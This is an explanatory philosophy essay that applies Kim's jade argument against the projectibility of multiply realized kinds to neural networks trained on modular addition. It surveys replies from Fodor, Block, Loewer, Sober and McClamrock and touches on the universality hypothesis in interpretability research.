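# Kim's projectibility objection and neural networks that perform one function by different mechanisms

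## What is being asked about neural networks, and in what terms?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples, through repeated adjustments to a large set of numbers, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Two networks can reach the same answers by different internal procedures. Philosophers of mind have argued over a similar situation since the 1960s, because different animals, and perhaps machines, may feel pain or remember things through different physical mechanisms. In 1992 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that a category of dissimilar mechanisms is like jade, which is two minerals under one name, and that observing something in some members gives no reason to expect it in the rest. Kim was writing about psychology, so applying his test to neural networks is a reconstruction of his argument.

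Suppose a researcher trains fifty networks to add modulo 59, which means adding two whole numbers and giving the remainder after division by 59. She finds that each network still gets every sum right after she deletes a tenth of its internal units. A colleague then gives her another network that also gets every sum right. Does she have good reason to expect that it will still do so after the same deletion?

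The deletion result held in all fifty networks, which is a good record, but the new network's correct answers do not show how it arrives at them. If its method differs from that of the other fifty, the slack she found may belong to their method and not to adding networks in general. She can take the correct answers for granted, since a network that got sums wrong would not count as an adder, but she has to infer the deletion result because it is not part of that definition.

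### Green, grue and kinds

Only some generalizations gain support from their instances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*, finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are. The two inferences have the same grammar, and Goodman, an American philosopher, showed how hard it is to say what distinguishes them.

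The invented word "grue" applies to a thing if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. If every emerald examined before *t* is green, then every one of them is also grue, so the evidence contains as many instances of "all emeralds are grue" as of "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses conflict about the first emerald examined after *t*, which would be blue if all emeralds were grue.

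Goodman argues that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject it, because whether a definition mentions a date depends on which terms are taken as basic. If "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) are basic, the definition of "green" mentions a date: a thing is green if it is examined before *t* and is grue, or is not examined before *t* and is bleen. Since neither vocabulary has a formal advantage, Goodman chooses between predicates (words or phrases that are true of some things and not of others) by their history of use. People have very long used "green" in predictions, both successful and unsuccessful, and have hardly used "grue" at all, so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses with equal records conflict, Goodman favors the one with the better entrenched predicate. On his definition, a hypothesis is projectible if it has positive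 instances, no counterinstances and some unexamined cases, and if this rule eliminates every hypothesis that conflicts with it. More loosely, a predicate or generalization is projectible when its observed positive instances give reason to expect the same of unobserved ones.

The researcher's problem differs a little from Goodman's. In "all emeralds are grue", the suspect word is "grue", and nobody doubts that emeralds belong together. In "all networks that add modulo 59 survive the deletion", the doubt is about whether the networks belong together, and surviving the deletion is an ordinary enough property. Entrenchment doesn't help much here either, because "network that adds modulo 59" is too new a phrase to have been used in many past generalizations.

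The researcher needs her networks to form what Kim calls a nomic kind, a grouping that supports laws or reliable generalizations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists fitness for inductive inference among the usual marks of a natural kind. It adds that this mark is not sufficient, since white things share a property but, as John Stuart Mill remarked, do not form a kind. The requirement that kinds should also figure in laws of nature is more contentious. We can rely on ducks having webbed feet without supposing that this is a law. Only the weaker, inductive mark matters for the researcher. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts categories such as water, dog and hurricane with arbitrary classes such as round and green things. We can learn about the next dog by studying a few others, but studying a pea and a green marble tells us nothing about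 the next round green object except that it will be round and green.

### One function, several realizers

In the 1950s some philosophers held that sensations are brain processes, much as water is H2O. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967 as "Psychological Predicates", set out what a defender of this theory must show. The defender must name a physical-chemical state that a creature is in whenever it is in pain and never otherwise. The state must be possible for the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and impossible for any creature that cannot feel pain. The match must also hold by natural law, so that it would extend to extraterrestrials if there are any. Because the theory covers every psychological state, it would be refuted by a single predicate, such as "hungry", that applies to both mammals and octopuses but corresponds to different physical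 states in each.

Putnam thought such a match was possible. Octopus and mammal eyes evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet are almost identical in structure. Pain might likewise have evolved to have the same physical basis everywhere in the universe, though he called that an ambitious hypothesis. He also saw that a defender could declare "mammal state or octopus state" to be a single physical state, but dismissed this as ad hoc.

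His own proposal was that pain is a functional state. A creature is described by a table that gives, for each internal state and sensory input, the probabilities of the next state and of the creature's movements. The table specifies how the states relate to one another and to the outside world, but not what they are made of. Members of a functional kind belong to it because of what they do (their inputs, outputs and role), not how they do it. The mechanism a particular system uses to perform the function is its realizer, and multiple realization is the performance of one function by different realizers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which humans have because of the hippocampus and bees because of structures called mushroom bodies. Any two brains differ in some way, so the encyclopedia's definition requires the realizers to be *relevantly* different,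 a qualification that matters a good deal for networks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* makes two further points that also apply to machines. First, the philosopher Terence Horgan suggested that even one person, at one moment, might realize the same type of mental state in several ways, so multiple realization need not involve comparing species. Second, Putnam later distinguished variety in composition from variety in computation, since systems might share a mental state without being in the same computational state. Any variety among the networks in the researcher's collection is in computation. They may all run on the same model of chip but use different procedures.

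In *Special Sciences*, Jerry Fodor (1974) extended Putnam's point about pain to science in general. He argued against the view that psychology, economics and every other science above basic physics must eventually reduce to physics. On the version he attacked, each law of the higher science has to match a law of physics, and "bridge laws" have to link each of its kinds to a physical kind. Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the rule in economics that bad money drives out good. If the law is true, it holds for monetary exchanges, some of which involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some a signature on a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be a long list of alternatives joined by "or". Fodor saw no chance that such a description picks out a physical kind.

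Fodor thought the "or" statement could not itself be a law, because joining laws with "or" does not make the result a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat. It is then true that sunlight-or-friction causes carbohydrate-synthesis-or-heat, but it does not follow that this is a law. So a kind in economics or psychology can support generalizations even if it corresponds to no kind in physics. The special sciences are autonomous in that they classify things in their own way, and physics does not have to supply the same classification.

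Fodor wrote that the view he opposed amounts to saying that things of different physical kinds "can have no projectible descriptions in common", and he asked why anyone should believe that. Any two things, however different in structure, share indefinitely many properties, and some of those might be the ones a special science needs. This is a fair challenge, but his positive case is conditional, since he asks the reader to suppose that Gresham's law is true or to substitute some true law of a future economics. People have to find out case by case whether a functional grouping has generalizations of its own beyond its definition.

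Fodor also tolerated exceptions to higher-level laws. Since the mechanisms under such a law are diverse, he expected some of them to misfire now and then, and he expected the lower-level science to explain why. Economists could eliminate the exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but then economics would have no general statements left to make. If the fifty-first network breaks down after the deletion, a reader who follows Fodor can treat it as an exception to an otherwise sound rule. He does not say in his paper how many exceptions a rule can have before it stops being a rule.

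### Inside a network

A network's weights are the numbers it adjusts as it learns. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to improve the network's answers on a set of examples. A run that starts from different random values (a different "seed") ends with different weights, even if everything else stays the same.

A modular-addition solver, for a modulus *n*, is a trained network that outputs the remainder of *a* + *b* on division by *n* for every pair of inputs from 0 to *n* − 1. If *n* is 59, there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs. For the inputs 40 and 30, the right answer is 11, because 40 + 30 = 70 and 70 − 59 = 11. The network's embedding first turns each input into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as the coordinates of a point. In networks that have attention, it then carries information from one place in the input to another, in proportions that the network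 computes as it runs. A hidden layer, between input and output, consists of units that each take a weighted sum of the numbers reaching them and apply a simple rule to it, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The network then gives each of the 59 possible answers a score, called a logit, which can be converted into a probability, and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

In-context learning is familiar from large language models, which are networks trained to continue text. Given "plum 4, fig 3, cherry", a capable model continues with 6, having picked up from two examples that each number is the word's letter count. An in-context learner is a system that can pick up a rule like this from examples in its input with no change to its weights. The limits of this ability are less clear than those of modular addition, where one can check all the pairs.

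Both phrases specify a task but not the mechanism. To find the mechanism, researchers look for circuits. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues that set much of the agenda for this work, defines a circuit as a part of the network's computation that consists of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is, roughly, a pattern of internal activity that occurs with a recognizable property of the input. Many of the circuits they studied had fewer than a dozen features. When a network adds, the circuit that does the adding is the realizer.

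### The universality hypothesis

Anyone who takes one network apart hoping to learn about others is in the same position as the researcher with the fifty-first. That hope usually rests on the universality hypothesis, that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. The reasoning is the same as in Putnam's example of the octopus eye, with training in place of evolution. Networks that start out different may develop the same structure because they are under the same pressure.

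According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the effort to understand large language models would be practically doomed if the universality hypothesis were false, because each network could have its own procedure for the same task. Universality could also fail less severely than this, with two or three circuits per task. A researcher could then study each circuit and learn to tell which one a given network uses.

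The evidence is mixed, partly because "similar" can mean several things. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects studies in which networks with different random starts, widths and architectures came to represent their inputs in similar ways, in some cases down to individual units. But networks could still use different procedures on similar representations. There is less evidence that their circuits are similar. *Zoom In* claimed that circuits are universal too, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) considers this established only in toy models and for specific tasks. This may be because few people check. *Position* (2026) points out that someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, typically does not know whether it exists in the next size up, or even in the same model trained from another seed.

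*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a more exact criterion for what has to match. Two training runs count as having learned the same features if rotating one network's internal coordinates lines its features up with the other's, even if the features look unrelated without the rotation. Tools that read a network's activity, once corrected for the rotation, should then transfer to a new network better than tools that work on individual weights. The paper's results on a toy network and a small language model fit that prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes strong universality, in which internal representations converge on one shared form, from weak universality, in which certain features and circuits merely recur. If only the weak form holds, a complete understanding of one model may still fail to carry over to another.

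The best-known challenge to the universality hypothesis comes from modular addition, which should be an easy case. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) recounts that Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on the same sums had learned disjoint circuits, called clock and pizza. The 2025 paper notes that if small networks can do this on one small task, a large language model might contain many disjoint circuits for a single task at once, which parallels Horgan's suggestion about people. However, its own analysis finds a shared geometry across the networks, and it concludes that universality may be true after all.

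If universality holds and all fifty-one networks contain the same circuit, the deletion result has a common source, and the researcher can expect it to hold again. If universality fails, her prediction could still be justified. All fifty-one networks might have more units than the task requires, and a network could have this spare capacity whatever method it uses to add. What she knows about the networks' size would then justify her prediction, and the fact that the fifty-first network adds correctly would contribute very little.

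## How does Kim argue from jade to pain?

By 1992 most philosophers of mind agreed with Putnam and Fodor that psychology does not reduce to physics, because pain and other mental states have many physical realizers, and that psychology is therefore a science in its own right. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, grants that mental states have many realizers but uses this premise to dispute that psychology is a science in its own right. If the realizers of pain are as dissimilar as Putnam and Fodor suppose, he argues, then pain is not a kind and there can be no single science of it.

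Kim starts from a gap in Fodor's argument. Fodor held that a list of dissimilar physical states joined by "or" is not a kind. By "kind" he meant something that appears in the laws of a science. This risks circularity: the list is not a kind because no law mentions it, and a statement that mentions the list is not a law because the list is not a kind. Kim remarks that calling such a list "wildly disjunctive" is "to label a problem, not to offer a diagnosis of it", and he looks for the diagnosis in projectibility.

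Laid out in order, his argument has seven steps:

1. Laws gain support from their instances. Seeing Fs that are G gives reason to expect the next F to be G.
2. "Jade is green" does not gain support in this way, because jade is two dissimilar minerals, and green samples of one give no reason to expect the other to be green.
3. In general, then, a grouping made up of dissimilar kinds is not itself a kind.
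4. Pain has dissimilar physical realizers in humans, reptiles and Martians. (Kim takes this premise from his opponents.)
5. Regularities about pain hold because of how its realizers work.
6. Evidence about human pain therefore gives no reason to expect the same of Martian pain, and pain is no more a kind than jade is.
7. There can be a science of human pain and a science of Martian pain, but no unified science of pain.

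### Green jade

People called both jadeite and nephrite "jade" long before anyone knew that the two have different molecular structures. With millions of green samples as evidence, they could reasonably have thought "jade is green" was a law. The statement also holds for hypothetical cases, as laws usually do. If jadeite and nephrite are each green by law, then this pebble would be green if it were jade.

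Projectibility is another mark of a law, and Kim argues that "jade is green" lacks it. He asks us to imagine checking the records and finding that all of the millions of green samples were jadeite. They would still support "jadeite is green", but they would give no support to "nephrite is green". Since "jade is green" amounts to both claims together, we should no longer consider it well confirmed. Yet every sample was a green piece of jade, and so a positive instance of "jade is green". These instances do not confirm the generalization as instances of a law normally would, and Kim's explanation is that jade is a disjunction of two kinds and not itself a kind.

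Kim also gives a more general argument. Suppose many observations support "all Fs are G". Every F is also a thing that is F or X, for any X, so the same observations are positive instances of "all things that are F or X are G". If they supported this broader claim in the way instances support a law, they would also support what it implies, including "all Xs are G". We could then confirm that claim for any X by observing only Fs.

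*Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block 1996) illustrates this with hypothetical records of 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, all of whom ibuprofen helped. Each of them has arthritis or lupus. If the records supported the claim that ibuprofen helps people who have arthritis or lupus, they would also support the claim that it helps people with lupus, though they contain no information about lupus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives a starker example. Sexually active men do not become pregnant, and all of them are sexually active adults. By the same reasoning, they would confirm that no sexually active adult becomes pregnant, and therefore that no sexually active woman does.

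Kim says that disjunctive predicates are harmless in themselves. Anything can be described with an "or", so if the wording were the problem, no generalization would be safe. For example, every emerald is either African or non-African, which makes "all emeralds are green" a conjunction of two claims, just like "jade is green". But "African or non-African emerald" names a single kind, whose members are alike in the ways that matter for induction. A disjunctive predicate causes problems for induction only when the two groups it covers are too dissimilar.

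That answer depends on what "dissimilar" means. In a footnote, Kim suggests that two kinds are heterogeneous just in case their disjunction is not a kind, which he calls one useful sense of the word. If it were the only sense, step 3 would be true by definition and would explain nothing. But Kim has a better basis for calling jadeite and nephrite dissimilar, because they differ in microscopic structure and many of a mineral's important properties depend on that structure. The difference is therefore a reason not to assume that what holds of one will hold of the other, and chemists can discover it without first deciding whether jade is projectible. African emeralds do not differ from other emeralds in any comparable way.

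### Pain in humans and Martians

For mental states, Kim replaces the chemistry with what he calls the Physical Realization Thesis. According to this thesis, a mental state occurs in a system when, and only when, the appropriate physical conditions are present, and the lawful relations among mental states are due to, and can be explained by, the properties of their physical realizers.

The appropriate conditions can vary from one type of creature to another, so no single physical state need accompany pain in all of them. But within systems of one structure, there is a physical state that is present exactly when pain is. Kim defends this claim about systems of one structure by imagining an engineer who builds a system with a given psychology. She has to control when pain does not occur as well as when it does, so she needs a physical state that is both necessary and sufficient for pain in that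 system. Kim allows that one system might use alternative mechanisms for the same mental state, in which case the physical condition itself has the form "A or B".

One possible law about pain is that sharp pains administered at random intervals cause anxiety reactions. Suppose that psychologists have confirmed it many times in humans, and that Martians feel pain through a vastly different mechanism. The law holds for humans because of how the human brain is wired, so according to Kim its truth for humans is no reason to expect it to hold for Martians. Martians may well become anxious too, but someone would have to study them to find out.

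The example works only if anxiety is not part of what makes a state pain. If it were, a Martian who stayed calm would not be in pain, and the law would hold for Martians by definition. Kim acknowledges in a footnote that some versions of functionalism have roughly this result, because they define mental states through a complete psychological theory, which may include this law. Similarly, the researcher's deletion result is not part of what makes a network count as adding, whereas giving correct sums is.

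A functionalist could object that pain is a second-order property rather than a list of brain states. On this view, being in pain means having some property that plays the pain role, with the typical causes and effects and the right relations to other mental states. Kim replies that if the human, reptilian and Martian states are the only properties that play this role, then having a property that plays it just is having the human state, the reptilian state or the Martian state. Functionalists therefore cannot reject that disjunction as too varied to be a scientific kind and still treat pain as one.

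Block presents this as a dilemma for those who think psychology is irreducible. If pain and the disjunction are both kinds, pain has a matching physical kind, and the argument against reduction fails. If neither is a kind, there is no science of pain as such. Kim thinks the second possibility is more likely.

### The argument from causal powers

Kim also has a more direct argument from two principles about causes. Under the Principle of Causal Individuation of Kinds, things belong to the same scientific kind insofar as they have similar causal powers. According to the Causal Inheritance Principle, when a physical state realizes a pain, that particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state. Kim argues that denying this means believing in powers that "magically emerge" at a higher level and that nothing at the lower level can account for.

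Together these principles seem to divide pain into more than one kind. Dissimilar realizers have dissimilar causal powers, and each pain inherits the powers of its realizer, so human pains belong to one kind and Martian pains to another. Kim connects this with jade by noting that causal powers involve laws and that laws are projectible regularities, so a grouping that does not support projection would not be a causal kind either. He calls this a rough chain of reasoning and does not work it out in detail.

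McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, finds an ambiguity in Kim's step from inherited causal powers to separate kinds. Kim might mean that some way of classifying things by their causal powers separates human pains from Martian ones, or that every such way does. The first claim is plausible, since one could classify pains by their complete physical powers. But Kim needs the second to conclude that pain is not a causal kind at all, and the Causal Inheritance Principle does not imply it. Two things can differ in their complete powers and still share some. Astronomers group orbiting bodies by mass, position and movement, and ignore what the bodies are made of. Programmers treat a variable as one variable even if it moves between memory locations while the program runs.

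McClamrock's objection seems right, and Kim's wording is compatible with it, since things can have *similar* causal powers without having all the same ones. But the objection doesn't defeat the jade argument, because human and Martian pains may share the powers that make them pains without giving us any reason to expect further similarities.

### Local reduction

None of this puts psychology in the same position as astrology or alchemy, Kim says, because psychological states have physical realizations that can explain them. What he proposes is to explain psychology one type of creature at a time, which he calls local reduction. One first restricts a psychological law to a species, for instance "in humans, pain causes anxiety". Then one finds the human brain state that occurs just when a human is in pain, and the one that occurs just when a human is anxious. If neuroscience has a law that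 the first state causes the second, the restricted psychological law follows from it. The corresponding law for Martians, if there is one, would need a derivation of its own from Martian physiology. (For neural networks, the counterpart would be a separate law for each circuit.)

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a comparison from the philosopher Berent Enç that makes this look less strange. Temperature is a different mechanical property in a gas than in a solid or a plasma. On Enç's view, thermodynamics still reduces to mechanics, but one domain at a time.

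A species may still be too broad a grouping, because people's brains differ from one another and each person's brain changes with age and injury. Kim replies that neuroscientists already assume that members of a species are similar enough for general results, and that this assumption is probably well grounded. He adds that if it is false, each person's psychology would still depend on that person's brain, though the groups might become too small to be worth studying. He accepts that human psychology can be a science only because of the "fortunate fact" that people do not differ hugely in the relevant ways. The encyclopedia also mentions Ronald Endicott's worry that once the groups are narrow enough to share a realizer, the theory may be matching individual events rather than types of event.

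Block had earlier asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answers that they share the pattern of causes and effects that defines pain. He thinks a functionalist can say no more than that, because functionalism denies that pains have a common inner nature. He leaves open whether to accept disjunctive properties and count pain as one, or to give up pain as a property and keep it as a concept.

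Jade shows how the second option would work. English speakers share criteria for calling a stone jade, such as color and hardness, so they have a concept of jade, but the concept does not correspond to a kind in nature. Pains would still exist, as pieces of jade do. Kim says that this view puts mentality on a par with "jade, tables, and adding machines". Adding machines are close to the researcher's networks. They exist, and a word for them is useful, but on this view there are no laws about adding machines as such. Kim writes that anyone who still wants a psychology of all creatures can join the separate psychologies together, but should then be careful about inductions. Kim later developed a doctrine of functional reduction, which Endicott (2023), in *Functional Reduction with a Third Step*, counts as the final pillar of Kim's metaphysics.

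### A calculation with two minerals

Kim gives no numbers here, so the following calculation is an interpretation of his argument, not part of it. Suppose that "jadeite is green" and "nephrite is green" each start with a probability of 0.5, and that geologists then verify the claim about jadeite. The effect on the probability that nephrite is green depends on how the two claims were connected beforehand.

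| | Claims independent | Claims linked |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand: both true | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Beforehand: only the jadeite claim true | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Beforehand: only the nephrite claim true | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Beforehand: both false | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| "Nephrite is green", once jadeite is verified | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "Jade is green", once jadeite is verified | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the claims are independent, the probability of "jade is green" doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5, although the geologists have learned nothing about nephrite. The general claim has become more probable only because one of the two ways it could have been false has been ruled out. Gemes, in *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, calls this content-cutting and gives an example with dice. The chance that the first die comes up even and the second odd is one in four. If we learn that the first die shows a six,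 we should raise that chance to one in two, but the second die is no more likely to be odd than before.

If the claims are linked, learning that jadeite is green raises the probability that nephrite is green from 0.5 to 0.9. (The 0.9 is the probability that both claims are true, 0.45, divided by the probability that the jadeite claim is true, 0.5.) If the link were weaker, with a 0.3 probability that both claims are true and each claim still at 0.5, the probability that nephrite is green would rise only to 0.6. Projectibility from one realizer to another therefore comes in degrees.

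Someone would need a background reason, beyond the numbers, to expect the two minerals to agree in color, perhaps a theory on which the same impurity colors both. A geologist could project from jadeite to nephrite, despite their different structures, only if she had a theory like that. Kim's story about the records is persuasive partly because it includes no such theory. Block's reply to Kim consists largely of reasons to expect links between realizers.

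The calculation also shows that Kim's definition of projectibility, which concerns the next F, is loose. Suppose that half of all jade is nephrite, and that each mineral is either always green or never green. If the claims about the two minerals are independent, the next piece of jade starts with a 0.5 chance of being green. Once the geologists have verified the jadeite claim, the chance rises to 0.75, because the next piece may be jadeite. So jade passes a literal reading of Kim's test. It fails only when we know that the next piece is nephrite, because the chance is then still 0.5.

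The researcher is in the first situation, because she does not know how her fifty-first network adds. If most adders use the same method as her first fifty, she has some reason to expect the new one to survive the deletion. She would lose that reason if she examined the network and found a different method with no known link to the old one. The reason would also be weaker if her colleague's laboratory trained its networks in a way that favored the other method.

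*The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) gives an example with a similar dependence. Suppose cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, and one is more dangerous than the other. The probability that a smoker gets lung cancer is then an average of the probabilities for the two carcinogens, weighted by how common each is among smokers. A figure from one country would be wrong for a country with a different mix of cigarettes.

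### The principle in footnote 25

Kim's argument about F or X relies on the principle that whatever a well-confirmed statement implies is itself well confirmed. In footnote 25 he distinguishes this from another principle, that evidence for a statement is also evidence for everything the statement implies. He notes that philosophers dispute the latter and says that he is not asserting it. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless attributes it to him.)

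"Confirm" has two senses, which *The Logic of Confirmation and Theory Assessment* (2012) traces to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Evidence confirms a hypothesis in the absolute sense if it leaves the hypothesis with a probability above some threshold, and in the incremental sense if it raises the hypothesis's probability. Kim's principle is correct in the absolute sense, because a statement can never be more probable than something it implies. It is false in the incremental sense, because in the example of the independent minerals, green jadeite raised the probability of "jade is green" but not that of "nephrite is green".

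To reach his absurd result, then, Kim needs observations of Fs to make "all things that are F or X are G" highly probable. Someone who defends disjunctive generalizations can reply that the observations only raise its probability, which is true and leads to nothing absurd. Kim would also have trouble insisting on the absolute sense, since he introduced projectibility as the power of instances to *strengthen* our confidence in the next case, and strengthening is incremental. High probability is also a poor measure of support because, as Gemes points out, evidence can lower a hypothesis's probability and still count as confirming it. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, evidence that lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.92 would count as confirmation.

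Gemes's notion of real confirmation would repair the argument. Evidence *really* confirms a hypothesis if it raises the probability of the hypothesis and of every part of its content. Gemes has to define "part" narrowly because any hypothesis implies the statement "either this hypothesis is true or the evidence is false", and evidence that falls short of proof makes that statement less probable. If such statements counted as parts, evidence would almost never really confirm anything. "Nephrite is green" does count as a part of "jade is green", so green jadeite really confirms "jade is green" only if it makes "nephrite is green" more probable. If the claims about the two minerals are independent, it does not, and Kim's verdict on jade follows without the principle about implication.

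However, the repaired argument proves less than Kim's version seems to. It shows that we can't project from Fs to just any X, but it leaves open whether we can project from an F to a particular X. We can't learn about an arbitrarily chosen disease by studying arthritis, but that is no evidence that we can't learn about Martian pain by studying human pain.

### Is pain the same property as the disjunction?

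Kim's identification of pain with a list of realizers requires the list to be complete. It must include every realizer that the laws of nature permit, not just those in creatures that actually exist, because a silicon robot might be able to feel pain even if nobody ever builds one. Pain and the disjunction of these realizers will then coincide in every situation that those laws allow, which Block calls nomic equivalence.

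Even this equivalence falls short of identity. Under different laws of nature, the brain state that realizes human pain might have quite different causes and effects. A creature in that state would still satisfy the disjunction, because that state is on the list, but the state would no longer play the pain role. A functionalist who defines pain by its role can therefore accept the equivalence and still hold that pain is a different property from the disjunction.

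Kim's argument probably doesn't need pain to be identical to the disjunction. If the two always coincide, evidence that bears on one should bear equally on the other. Block adds that this requires an objective notion of evidence, because someone who had never heard of the equivalence could reasonably project one and not the other. Sober argues that for someone who does know of it, evidence that a creature has one property is evidence that it has the other, on any probabilistic account of confirmation that takes this knowledge into account.

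Sober, though, takes this as a reason to stop worrying about disjunctions. The law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100°C could be written as a long list of temperatures joined by "or", and that would not make it a worse law. He grants that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while the realizers of a mental state may work in different ways, but he does not see why this difference should keep disjunctions out of laws.

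The equivalence leaves open whether both properties are projectible or neither is. Kim recognizes that one could assume pain is a kind and infer that the disjunction is one too. He finds it more compelling to reason from the disjunction to pain, because on the Physical Realization Thesis the physical facts explain the psychological ones. But that thesis allows the same regularity to have two explanations. Human wiring might connect pain with anxiety in one way and Martian wiring in another, and if there were a background reason to expect this, human evidence would bear on Martians. For pain to be like jade, the realizers have to be dissimilar in a way that leaves no such reason. Kim does not argue that they are, but takes their dissimilarity from Putnam and Fodor, who needed it only to show that no single physical kind matches pain.

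## How have philosophers answered Kim?

Most of Kim's critics concede that jade is not a projectible kind. McClamrock agrees, because he doubts that any interesting causal classification groups jadeite with nephrite and excludes everything else. But he calls jade a degenerate case, far simpler than the kinds that geneticists and computer scientists work with, and he complains that Kim has no other real example outside the mind. The critics dispute whether pain, or any other functional kind, resembles jade in the way that matters for induction.

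### Fodor and the open list

Fodor replied to Kim in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous after All These Years* (1997). He agrees that a disjunction of dissimilar kinds is not itself a kind (step 3 of Kim's argument), but he denies that pain is like jade (step 6). According to Block, one of Fodor's arguments depends on the difference between closed and open disjunctions. Jade is a closed disjunction because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade in any possible world. Glass altered to look and behave like jade would still not be jade. Pain, by contrast, is open because a silicon creature might feel pain even if none ever has.

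Block is not persuaded. He thinks that if geologists found an unknown stone with all of jade's superficial properties, people might well call it a third type of jade. He also thinks that an open-ended list of realizers helps Kim. Geologists could test both jadeite and nephrite, but nobody can test every realizer of pain, because the list has no known end, and the next one might not link pain with anxiety even if all the earlier ones did.

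Fodor's other argument concerns confirmation. Kim holds that if pain and the disjunction of its realizers coincide in every physically possible situation, then both are projectible or neither is. In *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, Loewer (2009) reports Fodor's answer that confirmation depends on which predicates a hypothesis contains, not just on what they are true of. Psychologists could then confirm "pain causes anxiety" even though nobody could confirm the corresponding statement about a long list of physical states. This fits scientific practice, since a biologist can have good evidence for Mendel's laws without knowing how physics makes them true.

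But if Sober is right, this does not help anyone who knows that the two predicates coincide. Kim can also ask his question without mentioning a disjunction. If the next creature in pain is a Martian with a very different nervous system, he can ask why anything observed in humans should bear on the Martian, and calling its state "pain" does not answer that question.

Fodor's last defense is that the special sciences have found reliable generalizations whose underlying mechanisms are physically diverse. He takes this as enough evidence that such regularities exist, whether or not anyone can explain them. On why there is anything except physics, he writes, "I don't even know how to think about why," and he suggests that the question is about as hard as why there is anything at all. He thinks that whether there are laws about pain depends on what the world is like.

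Kim can accept that the facts settle whether a functional kind is projectible and still ask how anyone would find out. If all the evidence comes from humans, it fits "pain causes anxiety" and "human pain causes anxiety" equally well. Fodor's favorite example, Gresham's law, avoids this difficulty. If the law is true, economists could observe it in economies that use coins, paper notes or cheques, so the evidence could come from several realizers. By contrast, every sample in Kim's story about the records turned out to be jadeite. Anyone who wants to project over a functional kind should therefore ask how many realizers the existing evidence covers.

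### Loewer's two worlds

Loewer objects to Fodor's readiness to leave the regularities unexplained. He distinguishes two ways economics might be independent of physics. On the modest view, economists have their own concepts and methods, but the physical facts and laws still determine which economic generalizations are laws. On the stronger view, it is a further basic fact, not determined by physics, that Gresham's law is a law. Loewer thinks Fodor holds the stronger view. He recalls a story Fodor liked to tell, in which God gives the angels a list of psychological laws and tells them that any physics will do as long as it makes those laws hold.

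Loewer tests the stronger view by imagining two worlds with exactly the same physical facts and physical laws. Gresham's law is an irreducible law of economics in only one of them. Since physical events realize every payment and every act of hoarding, the same payments and hoarding occur in both worlds, and bad money drives out good in both. The same things would also have happened in both worlds under other circumstances that physics allows. For example, if the German government had not issued so much paper money in the 1920s, people in both worlds would not have hoarded gold. Economists in the two worlds could make the same predictions and give the same explanations, so the extra law seems to make no difference.

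He finds one small exception. Perhaps Gresham's law would still have held if the basic laws of physics had been Newton's, and an irreducible law might make that true. But this can't be tested, because nobody can change the laws of physics.

The same reasoning applies to induction. Loewer imagines two scientists who project the same predicates from the same evidence, although only one believes in irreducible laws. They will be equally successful, and it would be odd to call either unjustified because of a fact that makes no difference to anything they could observe. So even if there were an irreducible law about pain, it would not be what justifies a projection from humans to Martians.

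Despite his criticism, Loewer disagrees with Kim and accepts that there are lawful regularities with many realizers. He thinks physics must ultimately explain how so many different arrangements of particles come to obey them, and he sees the start of that explanation in statistical physics.

Loewer uses an example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher to show what an explanation has to add to a physical account of each case. John Arbuthnot found in the early eighteenth century that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. Someone could in principle trace the chemistry of every conception, add up the births and show that boys were in the majority each year. Kitcher argues that this would still leave the pattern looking like a gigantic coincidence, whereas R. A. Fisher's explanation by natural selection shows why to expect it. Loewer thinks Kitcher has a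 point, but denies that irreducible laws would help. For a functional kind, the corresponding question is why different mechanisms keep giving the same result.

### Overlapping powers

One answer is that the mechanisms are partly alike. McClamrock objected to Kim that two things can differ in their complete causal powers and still share some of them. The subset view of realization is based on a similar idea. It holds that a mental property has some of the causal powers of each physical property that realizes it. *The Subset View of Realization*, which criticizes the view, lists Lenny Clapp (2001), Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson among the view's defenders. Suppose the state that realizes pain in humans has powers A, B, C and D, and the state that realizes it in Martians has A, B, E and F. Pain could then be the property of having A and B. On this view, a disjunction of dissimilar realizers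 can correspond to a real property, provided that the realizers share some causal powers, which goes against step 3 of Kim's argument.

The subset view has the same limit as McClamrock's objection. If A and B are only the powers that make a state count as pain, the overlap does not help anyone project a new finding from humans to Martians.

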